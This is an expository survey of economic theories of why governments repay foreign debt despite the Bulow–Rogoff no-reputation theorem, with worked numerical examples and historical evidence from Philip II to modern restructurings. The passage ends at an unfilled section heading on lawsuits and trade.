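The theories also differ on whether a debtor should accept forgiveness. Some economists had warned that a country would ruin its reputation if its creditors wrote off part of its debt. On Bulow and Rogoff's account, the country's reputation never allowed it to borrow, so it loses nothing by accepting. It may not gain much either. A country that owes 1,500 but can't be made to pay more than 1,200 pays the same 60 a year after its creditors forgive a tenth of the debt, and its payments fall only if they write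 off more than a fifth.

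## Which premises of the theorem can be rejected

Economists who still think that reputation can support sovereign debt must reject at least one premise of Bulow and Rogoff's proof. The country in the earlier example has an income of 300 in rich years and 100 in poor ones, borrows 100 at 10 per cent in each poor year, and owes 110 in the next rich one. If it defaults, it can deposit 90.91 in a foreign bank, withdraw 100 a year later, and consume more than if it had repaid. Economists who dispute the proof give various reasons why this plan might fail.

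### Banks that might keep the deposit

*Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) studies a world in which no court can make either banks or countries pay. When the country comes to withdraw its 100, the bank could therefore keep the money. The bank would return it only if it expected to profit from the country later, and competition leaves it no such profit. The country foresees this and never makes the deposit. Because it can't rely on savings instead, being excluded from borrowing is once again a penalty.

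Loans don't have this weakness, because the bank pays first and then only has to collect. Kletzer and Wright therefore predict that countries will get loans but not insurance. A lender can accept a smaller repayment after a bad year, but won't hand over money he doesn't expect to get back. In Kehoe and Cole's model (1994, *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*), reputation supports a large amount of borrowing if bankers can default on what they owe to governments, and none if bankers must honour their contracts.

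Kletzer and Wright also replace the threat of permanent exclusion, which is hard to believe because both sides would gain by starting again. Their lender stops lending until the country makes a payment that gives him the whole benefit of renewing the relationship. In the example, if welfare is again the logarithm of consumption, the country would pay up to about 230 in a rich year to return to the old terms. Such a payment leaves the country no better off than permanent exclusion would, and the lender has no reason to settle for less, since he gains by collecting it.

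A second lender who lends to the country while it is being punished risks not being repaid. Suppose he lends it 100 in a poor year and expects 110 back. When the 110 is due, the first lender offers to resume the old relationship if the country pays him 80. The country accepts and the second lender gets nothing, so he doesn't lend in the first place. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheating the cheater" and note that Avner Greif found similar punishments among medieval Maghribi traders. Other lenders need to know only that the country already has a lender, and they can learn this from a public loan contract even if no court will enforce it.

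Patience matters in this model, as it does in Barro and Gordon's. Kletzer and Wright consider a country whose output varies by about 4 per cent around its average, as in Latin America in the 1980s. If relative risk aversion is four, meaning that people dislike fluctuations quite strongly, lending can partly smooth consumption when the discount rate is below about 9 per cent, and completely smooth it when the rate is below about 4 per cent. With a risk aversion of three, the limits fall to about 5 and 2 per cent.

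The obvious defence of the theorem is that courts do make banks return deposits, even to unpopular governments. Bulow and Rogoff also claimed that their result holds even if nothing binds the banks. Kletzer and Wright deny this, but they assume that nobody can store goods from one year to the next. A country that can store gold at home doesn't need to trust any bank. So even if banks are dishonest, reputation can't support lending unless the country also has no good way to save at home.

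### Banks that punish together

An honest bank might still refuse a defaulter's deposit. In 2001 Mark Wright argued that competing banks can have reason to uphold one another's punishments. For instance, other banks might refuse to share later loans with a bank that helped a defaulter.

The example shows how strong that reason would have to be. The defaulter would pay a bank up to 110 in a rich year in return for 100 a year later, because even at that price it would be no worse off than if it had repaid. The bank breaks even at 90.91, so it could make a profit of up to 19.09 every second year. At that maximum, the present value of the profit is 110, the full amount of the unpaid debt. A bank will turn the deal down only if it would lose more by offending the other banks. If banks compete so hard that they make no profit on future loans, offending the others would lose them nothing. This reply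 therefore requires banks to profit from their joint business.

Banks may also organise their lending so that they can punish together. Uppal and Van Hulle, in *Limiting Punishment for Default on Sovereign Debt and the London Club*, consider bank syndicates, in which several banks make one loan jointly, and the London Club, a forum where commercial banks renegotiate government debts. In their model, banks form syndicates to commit in advance to a policy on forgiveness rather than to share risk. Wright, in *New Empirical Results on Default*, notes that theorists studying creditors' incentives have mostly examined whether creditors' coordination is credible.

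Even a credible agreement among lenders may not be enough, because a defaulter needs only one bank outside the group to take its deposit, or one broker to sell it American government bonds. Getting every seller of safe assets to refuse a defaulter seems much harder than coordinating the few dozen banks that lend to one country. The agreement would be more effective against a defaulter that wanted specialised insurance, which fewer firms sell.

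### Assets that match a country's bad luck

A country with unpredictable income needs assets that pay out when its income is low, and these may not exist. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck observe that governments usually default in identifiably bad times, repay part of what they owe, and can borrow again soon afterwards. They conclude that a sovereign loan works like an insurance policy that pays out in advance.

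Suppose a country's income is 300 or 100 each year with equal probability. It borrows 50 every year and repays 110 a year later if that year is good, and nothing if it is bad. The expected repayment is 55, so lenders break even at 10 per cent interest. The country consumes 240 in good years and 150 in bad ones. Lenders expect it not to pay in a bad year, so they excuse the default and lend another 50 at once. If it refuses to pay in a good year, they stop lending.

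If the country refuses to pay in a good year, it keeps the 110 but loses the new loan of 50, so it is 60 better off that year. Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter would then buy a contract that pays only in bad years. If nobody sells one, the country has to put the 60 in an ordinary deposit, which grows to 66 by the next year. If that year is bad, it can withdraw 50 and keep its consumption at 150. But a second bad year would leave it with only 117.6 to consume, and the chance that the first two years are both bad is one in four. The risk falls over time, because the country deposits 60 in good years and withdraws only 50 in bad ones. Whether exclusion from future loans deters default therefore depends on how much the country fears a run of bad years at the start.

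*Sustainable debt* (2021), by Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis, gives a more general version of this reply. They keep the premise that debt can't be rolled over for ever, but assume that markets don't offer insurance against every risk. Reputation alone can then sustain debt, because a defaulter has to protect itself with its own savings.

A defaulter may be unable to insure itself even if markets cover every risk. Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in *Forgiving and Forgetting Reconsidered* (1992), which is summarised in Cole and Kehoe's *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1997). Suppose a coffee-exporting country wants an asset that pays 1 only when coffee is cheap. The market offers a bond that always pays 1 and a share in a plantation that pays 1 only when coffee is expensive. The country can get the payoff it wants by buying the bond and selling the share short. But selling short means promising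 to pay 1 when coffee is expensive, and nobody accepts such a promise from a country that has just defaulted. A defaulter can only buy assets, so it has to bear some risk, and fear of that risk may make it repay.

However, a bank could hold both positions and sell them to the exporter as a single product, on which the exporter would never owe anything. A put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, is such a product, and Mexico has bought put options for many years to protect its oil revenue. Pesendorfer's argument therefore needs a reason why nobody offers the product. But options on commodity prices don't cover other risks, such as a failed harvest or a civil war, and Bulow and Rogoff never measured how much debt those risks could support.

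Excusable default also requires lenders to see whether the country had bad luck. In *Efficient Sovereign Default*, the government has some private information, so lenders can't just rely on what it reports. Defaults and temporary exclusion then occur, and the arrangement wouldn't work without them. After a default, both sides would gain from renegotiating if they could promise never to do so again. The public in Canzoneri's model has a similar problem, because it sometimes has to punish a central bank that made an honest mistake.

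### Interest rates that let debt roll over

The proof also assumes that the present value of the country's income is finite, which fails if interest rates stay below the growth rate. In *Bubbles and Self‐Enforcing Debt*, Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009) drop this assumption and find that reputation can then support debt, even though a defaulter can still save.

Their condition is that new loans must exactly cover a borrower's old debt. Suppose interest is 2 per cent, and a country has borrowed 100, the most that lenders allow. A year later it owes 102. If its new limit is also 102, it can repay the old loan without using its own money. A country that defaults and can no longer borrow is in the same position, since it owes nothing and can raise no new cash. The country therefore gains nothing by defaulting. If the new limit were only 101, it would have to pay 1 of its own money, and it would default.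 If the limit were 103, repaying would be better than defaulting, and lenders could safely lend more. Competition therefore pushes the limit up by exactly 2 per cent a year.

This can continue for ever if the economy grows faster than 2 per cent a year. If it grows by only 1 per cent, debt will eventually exceed anything the country could pay. Lenders would stop at some point, and earlier lenders, foreseeing this, would refuse to lend too. Bulow and Rogoff take the interest rate as given because their country is small, while Hellwig and Lorenzoni let it adjust. When borrowers can't promise to repay much, savers have few assets to buy and must accept a low return, which makes keeping access to credit worthwhile for borrowers.

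The best defense of the theorem is that this debt is unusual, because lenders as a group never get their money back from the country's own resources. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that private debt of this kind supports the same outcomes as government bonds that no taxes will ever repay, or as a bubble, an asset that people value only because they expect to sell it to somebody else. A bubble can burst if people stop expecting new buyers. It may also never form, because interest rates can be too high for endless rollover if a government can back its own bonds by taxing even a modest part of people's income. Hellwig and Lorenzoni's result shows that the proof depends on the premise of finite income, but it doesn't explain why a country would make net payments to its creditors year after year.

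### Governments that cannot hold on to savings

Manuel Amador has argued that political turnover can stop a country from accumulating assets even when it is free to save, because a government that saves may be leaving the money to its opponents.

Suppose two parties have an equal chance of governing in any future year, and each cares only about what the country consumes while it is in office. The party in office then gives every later year half the weight it otherwise would. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the country owes 105 on its loan of 100. The first two rows show consumption with and without repayment.

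| | Rich years | Poor years |
|---|---|---|
| The country repays | 195 | 200 |
| It defaults and each government saves what it likes | 268 | 134 |
| It defaults and keeps to a savings rule | 205 | 200 |

After a default, the party in office deposits only about 32 in a rich year, although it would need to deposit 95 to keep consumption at 200 in the next poor year. Defaulting raises its welfare by 0.32 in the first year but lowers it by 0.51 over all later years, after discounting and allowing for the chance of being out of office, so it repays. A party that won't save can still be willing to repay because one repayment keeps loans available for ever, while one deposit helps for only a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the gain from defaulting rises to 0.35 and the loss falls to 0.22, so the party defaults.

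The last row of the table suggests that if two parties fear future overspending enough to repay foreign banks, they should also be able to keep a savings rule between themselves. Each would follow the rule because breaking it would bring back the overspending in the second row. The rule is easier to keep than the loan contract, since it leaves 205 to consume in rich years instead of 195. The reply therefore works only if people expect a default to end both cooperation between the parties at home and the country's access to loans. Many developing countries have also built up large foreign reserves since the late 1990s, so rivalry between parties doesn't always prevent saving.

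### Damage outside the loan market

All of these replies are attempts to show that exclusion from borrowing would harm a defaulter. Cole and Kehoe instead accept that a defaulter can save safely at the market rate, and look for other ways default could harm it. They distinguish partial reputation, where default affects only how lenders treat the country, from general reputation, where default also affects how people who never lent to the country treat it.

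They first confirm that the theorem survives when lenders are unsure of the government's type. In their model, a committed government suffers a large loss from breaking any contract, while an opportunistic one breaks contracts whenever that pays. Suppose the country has a project every second year that requires 100 and returns 150. It starts with no money, so it borrows 100 and must repay 110. When the repayment falls due, an opportunistic government can keep the whole 150 and deposit 90.91, which grows to the 100 needed for the next project. It never needs to borrow again, so it doesn't mind if everybody knows it is opportunistic.

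This explains why a small chance that the borrower is committed supports so little lending. In Barro's model, a small chance that the policymaker is committed can restrain an opportunist for years, because exposure brings high expected inflation in every remaining year. But exposure does not harm a borrower that has already saved enough. If every opportunist defaults, a bank will lend 100 only if there is at least a 73 per cent chance that the government is committed, even if the government promises it all of the 150. Cole and Kehoe prove that borrowing shrinks to zero as the chance of a committed government falls to zero, provided that the number of periods also grows.

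They then add a relationship that the country can't replace with savings. Suppose foreign companies produce oil worth 60 a year in the country and need to receive 40 of it to cover their costs. Once the oil is out of the ground, the government could take all of it. If the companies trust the government not to, it gains 20 a year. If a default would make them leave, the government does best either to keep all its promises or to break them all at once. If it breaks them when it owes 110, it gains 150, the unpaid debt plus the companies' 40. But it loses 20 a year from the next year on, which has a present value of 200 at 10 per cent. So it repays, as it would for any debt up to 160.

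The loss must last a long time to have this effect. If the companies returned after five years, the government would lose only about 76 and would default. They would have to stay away for at least 15 years. Lenders may not punish a default for that long. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018), for example, a defaulter's interest rate falls over time, and outside investors might become more forgiving too.

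Cole and Kehoe explain in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* why some relationships can't support debt. A second loan from bankers in another country doubles both what the government could gain by defaulting and what it could lose, so the decision to default is the same. The trust created by building a single space station together is valuable only until the station is finished. A relationship can support debt only if it keeps producing benefits, as foreign investment or a mutual defence pact can.

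### Why a default would alarm anybody else

In the version with no last period, the oil companies need not react when the government defaults on its bank loans. If they expect it to honour oil contracts even after such a default, it will, and the country cannot borrow. If they would leave after any default, the country can borrow. Both outcomes are equilibria, which is the coordination problem Rogoff found in Barro and Gordon's model.

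A default can damage a government's other dealings when outsiders don't know whether the government is committed or opportunist. In Cole and Kehoe's model, a committed government keeps every kind of promise, so a default on bank loans proves to the oil companies that they face an opportunist. If the game has a known last period, nobody will then work with that government. If the government is patient, even a tiny chance that it is committed is enough to support as much debt as full commitment would for most of a long game.

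Cole and Kehoe claim that general reputation supports debt whatever other types of government exist, as long as one type hates breaking contracts with both banks and investors. That seems too strong. Suppose that out of 100 governments, 5 keep all their promises, 5 keep their promises to investors but not to banks, and 90 are opportunists. If a government defaults on its bank loans, investors know that it is one of the other 95. The chance that it is reliable towards them falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. But by Cole and Kehoe's own reasoning, a small chance is enough to make an opportunist treat investors well for most of a long game. So investors stay, the default does the government little harm, and banks shouldn't lend. General reputation supports debt only if people think that honesty towards banks and honesty towards investors go together.

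Cole and Kehoe's main example is Peru. President Alan García took office in 1985, limited foreign debt payments to 10 per cent of exports, and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalise the banks. Cole and Kehoe think investors left because his early actions had ruined his reputation for respecting property. This is plausible, but investors had seen him break oil contracts as well as limit debt payments, so we can't tell from this episode whether they would have left over the debt limit alone.

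A default must also reveal something people didn't already know. Fourakis (2025) builds a model in which markets learn whether a government is responsible, and fits it to data on how credit histories affect borrowing terms. He finds that recent defaulters have poor reputations because they ran up debt rapidly beforehand, and that the decision to default reveals little by itself. If the same is true of other investors, much of the damage to general reputation happens before the government decides whether to pay, so that damage can't deter the default.

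### Reputation or direct sanction

Bulow and Rogoff could accept the oil example and keep their second theorem by counting the 20 a year that the government loses as a direct cost of default, as they did with the damage from a trade war. Cole and Kehoe reply that a trade war has no particular connection to a default, since a trade war following a default is just one equilibrium among many. In their own model, hidden types explain why investors react to a default.

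The two accounts differ on who has to act. Creditors have to impose a sanction themselves or persuade a court or government to do it, and that government may refuse for diplomatic reasons. Cole and Kehoe see little evidence that creditors enforced repayment in this way in the twentieth century. An oil company that leaves because it expects to lose its money isn't punishing anyone, and nobody has to persuade it to leave. Similarly, no worker in the Barro–Gordon model has to decide to punish the central bank.

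The accounts also differ about bargaining. Creditors who control a sanction can give it up in exchange for partial repayment, so a country can threaten delay to win a large haircut. But banks don't control whether oil companies trust the country, so they can't offer to restore that trust. In that case, a settlement protects the country only if outsiders see it as a response to bad luck rather than a broken promise.

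The two theories therefore predict different effects from changes in the law. If countries repay because they fear sanctions, stronger immunity for foreign governments in American and British courts would reduce how much they can borrow. If they repay to protect their general reputation, such a change would matter much less, and a country that depended heavily on foreign investors could borrow even if no creditor could interfere with its trade. After a default, the sanctions theory predicts losses mainly in trade and in assets that creditors can reach, while the general reputation theory predicts that companies with no connection to the loans will also stay away.

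## Do lenders punish default? Models of learning and the historical record

Countries that have defaulted recently tend to pay high interest rates even on small debts, and they often default again. A few win back lenders' trust, usually after decades of paying. Amador and Phelan explain this pattern with a model in which lenders can't see a government's type and the type can change.

### How a country regains trust

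As in Barro's model of inflation, a government is either committed or opportunistic. Each year there is a small chance that one kind of government replaces the other without lenders noticing. A default wipes out the whole debt and proves that the government is opportunistic. The country faces no other penalty and can issue new bonds immediately. Until it defaults, an opportunistic government borrows exactly as lenders expect a committed one to borrow, because borrowing differently would reveal that it is opportunistic.

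The opportunist defaults at random times, for much the same reason that Barro's policymaker inflates at random. A government that chooses at random must be equally well off whether it defaults or repays. Defaulting always returns it to the same starting point, with no debt and no reputation, so it must also be equally well off one year and twenty years after its last default. Its debt and the payments it owes grow over those years, so it can keep its consumption steady only if lenders pay more and more for its new bonds. They do so because they think default is becoming less likely. An opportunist is more likely to default each year, but a government that keeps repaying is less and less likely to be an opportunist. In Barro's model these two effects cancel out, while here the second is stronger.

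After a certain number of years, any opportunist would have defaulted, so lenders are certain that a government still paying is committed. Amador and Phelan call this point the graduation date. From then on, repayment doesn't improve the country's reputation, and its bond price stays constant. The price remains below that of a riskless bond because a committed government may still be replaced by an opportunist, which would default at once.

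In the numerical example, an opportunist government has a 1 per cent chance each year of being replaced by a committed one, and a committed government has a 2 per cent chance of being replaced by an opportunist. Lenders can earn 1 per cent elsewhere. A riskless bond would have a price of 1.

| | Just after a default | At graduation, 31 years later | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the government is committed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
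| Bond price | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Interest rate | about 15% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of default per year | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Debt, share of annual income | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Consumption, share of income | 100.3% | 100.3% | 97% |

The countries with the most debt pay the lowest interest rates because they have gone longest without defaulting. Fewer than one country in ten gets through the 31 years without another default, so graduation takes nearly 200 years on average.

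The model also explains why defaults are hard to predict. Suppose lenders think a government is committed with probability 0.4 when its income falls permanently, and its debt now requires a reputation of 0.5. An opportunist then defaults immediately with probability 1/3. If the country pays, Bayes' rule raises lenders' belief to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5. On average, one in five countries in this position would default after the same shock. Michael Tomz and Mark Wright found in *Do Countries Default in 'Bad Times'?* (2007) that only about six in ten defaults since 1820 began when output was below trend. Random default would fit this weak relationship, but so would defaults caused by political changes that output figures don't capture.

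### Who repays

An opportunistic government in the example spends 0.3 per cent more than the country's income every year until it defaults. It makes its payments to lenders, but always raises more by selling new bonds. It defaults once new bonds would no longer cover both its payments and the extra 0.3 per cent, even if they would still raise slightly more than it pays. In the working paper, only committed governments pay lenders more than they receive from them. In the long run they pay nearly 3 per cent of income a year. Lenders break even because a committed government sometimes replaces an opportunistic one before it defaults, and takes over the debt.

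This is closer to Bulow and Rogoff's first theorem than it looks. They proved that a borrower who prefers more to less won't make net payments just to protect its reputation. Amador and Phelan's opportunist is such a borrower, and it never makes net payments. The debt has value only because some governments can't default, a possibility that Bulow and Rogoff excluded. If committed governments become rarer, the opportunist can get less from lenders. In a version with bonds that never mature and otherwise similar assumptions, the wait for graduation lengthens from about 23 to 40 years when the yearly chance of a committed government taking over falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent. As that chance approaches zero, so does the amount the opportunist can get.

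An opportunist also gains nothing from a good reputation in this equilibrium, because the larger debt that comes with it exactly offsets the benefit of cheaper credit. High interest rates after a default, followed by a slow return of trust, are therefore evidence that lenders learn, but the same pattern would appear even if reputation never induced an opportunist to make a net payment.

### Why a larger haircut does more damage

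Most defaulting governments repay part of what they owe, and those that impose larger haircuts later pay higher interest rates. This is puzzling because a larger haircut leaves a country with less debt and so better able to pay. Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Partial Default*, extend their model to explain it. In the extended model, bad luck sometimes forces a committed government to impose a haircut, though never to repudiate the entire debt. An opportunistic government can impose a haircut of any size whenever it likes.

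If opportunists never imposed small haircuts, lenders would blame a small haircut on bad luck. An opportunist could then impose one to reduce its debt and improve its reputation at the same time. If lenders expected opportunists to impose small haircuts on a known date, a small haircut on that date would prove that the government was opportunistic, so it would do better to repudiate all its debt. An opportunist must therefore choose at random between haircuts of different sizes, which it will do only if the extra damage to its reputation from a larger haircut cancels the benefit of the extra debt relief.

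Suppose lenders think a government is committed with probability 0.6. Each year, a committed government has a 0.5 per cent chance of being forced by bad luck into a 25 per cent haircut, and the same chance of being forced into a 75 per cent haircut. Suppose also that an opportunist has about a 1.1 per cent chance each year of imposing the smaller haircut and a 6.75 per cent chance of imposing the larger one. The smaller haircut then lowers lenders' belief from 0.6 to 0.4, and the larger one lowers it to 0.1. Lenders charge more after the larger haircut because it is stronger evidence of opportunism, even if they have no wish to punish the government.

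Amador and Phelan built this model to explain a pattern that others had already found in the data, so the pattern isn't an independent test of the model. Creditors would also charge more after a large haircut if they were taking revenge, or if the haircut showed that the economy was weaker than they had thought.

### A patient country with a bad name

In both of Amador and Phelan's models, a bad borrower imitates a good one. In *Living in Infamy*, Stangebye and Wright (2026) model two types of government that are both free to default, but one is more patient and so less inclined to borrow and default. They construct an "infamous" equilibrium with the opposite pattern, in which the patient government has to borrow like the impatient one, so its borrowing can't reveal its type. They suggest that this is why many low- and middle-income countries have no private capital markets. A country may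 thus have a bad reputation even though its present government is no more inclined to default than a trusted one.

In the model in Fourakis (2025), *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation*, a responsible government can set itself apart by borrowing less. It borrows about a quarter less than it would if lenders knew its type, and it defaults less than a fifth as often. An irresponsible government imitates it while debt is low, then gives up and borrows rapidly. Because this restraint makes defaults rarer, revealing every government's type would harm the average citizen as much as a permanent 0.85 per cent loss of consumption. A fiscal rule that limited borrowing could also do harm. It would force the irresponsible government to borrow less, so the responsible one would have to cut back even further to set itself apart, and might stop trying.

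In Fourakis's model, low borrowing from private lenders can be a sign of a responsible government, while in Stangebye and Wright's, a responsible country may have little access to private lenders because they can't tell that it is responsible. Both models include reasons to repay besides reputation. Fourakis's, for example, also assumes that default causes direct harm and temporary exclusion from borrowing.

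### Did lenders remember past defaults?

The first large historical studies found little sign that default hurt a government's later borrowing. In *How Sovereign Debt Has Worked* (1989), Peter Lindert and Peter Morton examined the foreign bonds of ten countries from 1850 onwards. They concluded that investors took little notice of a government's repayment record and seldom punished defaulters, whether by denying them later credit or in any other way. Yet the record would have helped investors judge risk, because countries that had defaulted before 1930 were roughly 70 per cent more likely than others to default in the 1930s.

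Erika Jorgensen and Jeffrey Sachs compared five Latin American countries in *Default and Renegotiation of Latin American Foreign Bonds in the Interwar Period* (1989). Argentina kept paying its national debt during the Depression, while Bolivia, Chile, Colombia and Peru defaulted. After the Second World War, Argentina had no better access to foreign lenders than the others.

These findings count against a theory in which lenders exclude defaulters for a long time. They don't support an explanation based on sanctions either, because Lindert and Morton found few. Two other explanations remain. By the 1940s private lenders had almost stopped lending to poorer countries, whatever their record. Lenders may also have excused defaults during a worldwide depression, as they would in Grossman and Van Huyck's model. If so, Argentina still gained less from paying than reputation theory predicts, because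 paying in such bad times should have been strong evidence of commitment.

Michael Tomz reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of lending. He distinguished first-time borrowers from "seasoned" borrowers, which had an established record of repayment. New borrowers paid higher interest rates, but their rates fell towards those of seasoned borrowers as they kept up their payments. A country that paid when investors expected it to default improved its reputation more than one that paid in easy times.

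The fall in rates as new borrowers built a record supports the view of reputation as belief, since lenders who ignored a country's record would have had no reason to lower its rate. But a new borrower is often a new state, and its economy and tax system may become stronger while it builds a record. Lenders could also have learned how vulnerable it was to sanctions, in which case a lower rate would reflect trust in the sanctions. The lower rates also do not show that governments repaid their debts in order to get them.

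Tomz uses Argentina in the 1930s to argue more directly against the sanctions explanation. Argentina paid both its British and its American bondholders. The usual account is that it paid because Britain, its main market for beef, could have restricted trade. That doesn't easily explain the payments to Americans, since the United States bought much less from Argentina and had less power to retaliate. The Argentine government may, however, have thought that defaulting on one group of bondholders would alarm the other.

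### Borrowers that creditors could not sanction

Philip II of Spain borrowed heavily from bankers in the sixteenth century and stopped payments four times. Neither courts nor bankers could force him to pay. Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth argue in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2011) that his Genoese bankers could still cut him off because they lent in overlapping groups. A banker who lent to the king during a dispute could expect him to default on that loan once the others offered to settle. This is the mechanism that Kletzer and Wright described, and it supports the view that reputation works when lenders cooperate. However, the bankers also moved the king's money across Europe to pay his troops. Savings held at home would not have replaced that service, so losing it was closer to a direct sanction.

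The American states provide a cleaner case. They borrowed heavily in the 1830s, largely from Europeans, to build canals and railways and set up banks. Between 1841 and 1843, eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted. William English's *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (1996) studies what followed. The Constitution protected the states from lawsuits by individual creditors, and in 1934 the Supreme Court refused to let Monaco sue Mississippi over bonds from the 1830s. A foreign government couldn't easily restrict one state's trade, because the goods could leave through another state's ports, and attacking one state would have meant war with the whole country.

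Most of the defaulting states nevertheless repaid in full, while Mississippi and Florida repudiated their debts. English found that the states that repaid could generally borrow again, but those that repudiated could not. He concluded that states repaid to protect their reputation with lenders, since creditors had no sanctions to impose.

This is probably the best historical evidence against Bulow and Rogoff's claim that lending depends on direct sanctions. But it can't show that exclusion from loans alone was enough. States also wanted settlers and private investment in their banks and railways, and repudiation might have driven both away, as Cole and Kehoe's theory of general reputation predicts. Other Americans also had reason to press for payment, because European investors were refusing to lend even to the federal government in 1842. And the states that repudiated differed from the rest.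 Mississippi and Florida had borrowed mainly to finance banks that had since failed, so later lenders may have avoided them because they were bad risks for reasons other than the repudiation.

English's case doesn't settle what happened elsewhere in the nineteenth century. Cole and Kehoe, in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, acknowledge that creditor countries invaded debtors to enforce repayment at the time, and Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier argue in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (2010) that force and foreign control of a debtor's revenue were effective between 1870 and 1913. Tomz doubts that creditors could count on force, because governments sent gunboats mainly over other disputes, such as harm to their citizens. Even if Mitchener and Weidenmier are right, military force can't explain why governments repay today.

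### Interest rates after modern defaults

*Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (2013), by Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch, covers all 180 debt restructurings between governments and foreign private creditors from 1970 to 2010, in 68 countries. The average haircut was 37 per cent. They found that governments that imposed larger haircuts later paid more to borrow and took longer to regain access to credit. Earlier studies had treated all defaults alike, and most had found effects that lasted less than three years.

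A spread is the extra interest a country pays compared with a safe borrower. As Fourakis summarises the results, the average restructuring raised spreads by 1.5 to 3 percentage points for about two years, and the effect then quickly disappeared. The size of the haircut made little difference at first, but larger haircuts were still raising spreads up to seven years later. This fits learning better than a fixed penalty for every default. Another explanation might be that countries in deeper trouble need larger haircuts and stay in trouble for longer. Cruces and Trebesch allow for measurable differences in countries' economies, but lenders may know about problems that the figures don't show.

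Even if the effect is entirely due to lost reputation, it seems too small to explain why countries pay. A country that owes 50 per cent of a year's income and imposes the average haircut saves 18.5 per cent of a year's income and still owes 31.5 per cent. If its interest rate on all the remaining debt is 3 points higher for two years, it pays extra interest worth about 1.9 per cent of a year's income, roughly a tenth of what it saved. If the higher rate lasted seven years, the extra interest would be 6.6 per cent, about a third of what it saved. Both figures overstate the cost, because much of the remaining debt would keep its old interest rate. A government deterred from default must therefore fear something else as well, such as being unable to borrow at all.

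Fourakis tested directly whether investors learn about governments, using the prices of credit default swaps (contracts that insure bondholders against default) and forecasts by the International Monetary Fund. His data cover 78 countries from 2010 to 2019 and exclude countries that were in default or restructuring. A larger budget deficit than expected raises future debt, which alone should make default more likely, so Fourakis controlled for changes in the forecasts of debt, growth and other conditions and looked for any further effect of the surprise.

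He found that when a government's deficit exceeded the forecast by 1 per cent of national income, the odds of a later default implied by the swaps rose by about 2 per cent. For a typical safe country, that means only 0.06 percentage points of extra risk, but for the riskiest twentieth of cases the increase was 0.2 points. Unexpected inflation had a similar effect, but he detected no effect from surprises in economic growth. Governments control deficits and inflation more directly than growth, so this pattern suggests that investors were learning about the policymaker and not just about the economy.

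The result supports the view of reputation as belief but provides little evidence about sanctions. A deficit could still reveal problems that official forecasts overlook, such as hidden debts or weak tax collection. Swap prices also include an extra return for bearing risk, so they may rise when investors become less willing to bear it, even if their estimate of the probability of default hasn't changed.

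If Fourakis's model is right, a default adds little to what investors have already learned. In the model, about 98 per cent of countries with high spreads in normal times are the irresponsible type, and lenders are almost certain that they are. Debt relief does little for these governments because they borrow their way back into crisis within two or three years. After a shock as large as the pandemic, responsible governments have high spreads too, and relief can help them for about a decade.

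### Creditors who leave and creditors who stay

If the threat of exclusion makes countries repay, defaulters should be unable to borrow for a long time. Earlier studies found that exclusion typically lasted three to seven years. In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) find much shorter periods. They use confidential World Bank data on 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign creditors provided to public borrowers in 120 developing countries between 1970 and 2020.

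Earlier researchers mostly counted a country as excluded until its total debt to private creditors began to rise. This can be misleading, because a country that borrows 100 from new lenders while repaying 150 to old ones looks excluded. Ecuador defaulted in 1999 and its total debt fell for six years in a row, but several banks lent to it during that time, including some that had never done so before. Graf von Luckner and Horn instead check whether any single creditor's claims on the country have increased.

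| What counts as renewed access | Median wait after default | Share of defaulters within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any private creditor increases its lending | 9 months | 61% |
| A creditor at least doubles its lending | 12 months | 52% |
| A creditor with no existing claims lends | 14 months | 45% |
| Total debt to private creditors rises | 36 months | 18% |

Their draft also gives figures of 26 months and 30 per cent for the last measure, but whichever figures are used, that measure greatly overstates the wait. More than three quarters of defaulters borrowed from private lenders before they had settled with their old creditors. Loans from new creditors are the strongest evidence, because an existing creditor may lend only so that the country can keep paying it interest.

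These results are hard to reconcile with Eaton and Gersovitz's version of reputation. If the country in their example defaulted in a rich year and lenders excluded it for only nine months, it could borrow again in the next poor year, so it would lose nothing.

However, the number of creditors with outstanding claims on a defaulter falls by about half within roughly five years. More than half of defaulters issue no new international bond for at least ten years. The creditors that still lend are more often specialists in risky countries. After defaulting in 1982, Brazil took until the early 2000s to regain lenders as cautious as those it had before.

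The volume of lending also falls after a default. Countries have to borrow a lot before they can default, so a simple comparison misleadingly shows them borrowing more afterwards. Graf von Luckner and Horn therefore compare each creditor's lending to a defaulter with the same creditor's lending to other countries in the same year, and allow for the usual amount of business between each pair. They find that new lending is 53 per cent lower after a default. It is about 90 per cent lower in the fourth year and takes more than a decade to recover fully.

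This favours a weaker form of reputation, in which lenders judge a defaulter differently and only some of them come back. The comparison rules out a creditor's shortage of money as the explanation, but the cause could still be a change in the defaulting country, such as a recession that makes lending riskier or a new government that wants to borrow less. Interest rates rise only moderately, which may mean that countries choose to borrow less rather than pay more.

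Some of the missing bonds may also reflect coordinated punishment. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond while in default on its old ones, the London Stock Exchange refused to recognise trading in new bonds of any government that had failed to pay interest on earlier loans. Members applied the rule to everyone, so a single investor couldn't undermine it by forgiving the borrower. Courts can have a similar effect today.

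Governments can also borrow from official creditors, such as other governments and international institutions. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Official creditors and partial default transform dominant model of sovereign debt*, these creditors provided more than half of all sovereign borrowing in 30 emerging markets between 1970 and 2019. Official lending also tends to rise around a default, as private lending falls, which makes the loss of private lenders less painful and probably less of a deterrent.

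### Lawsuits, seizures and lost trade

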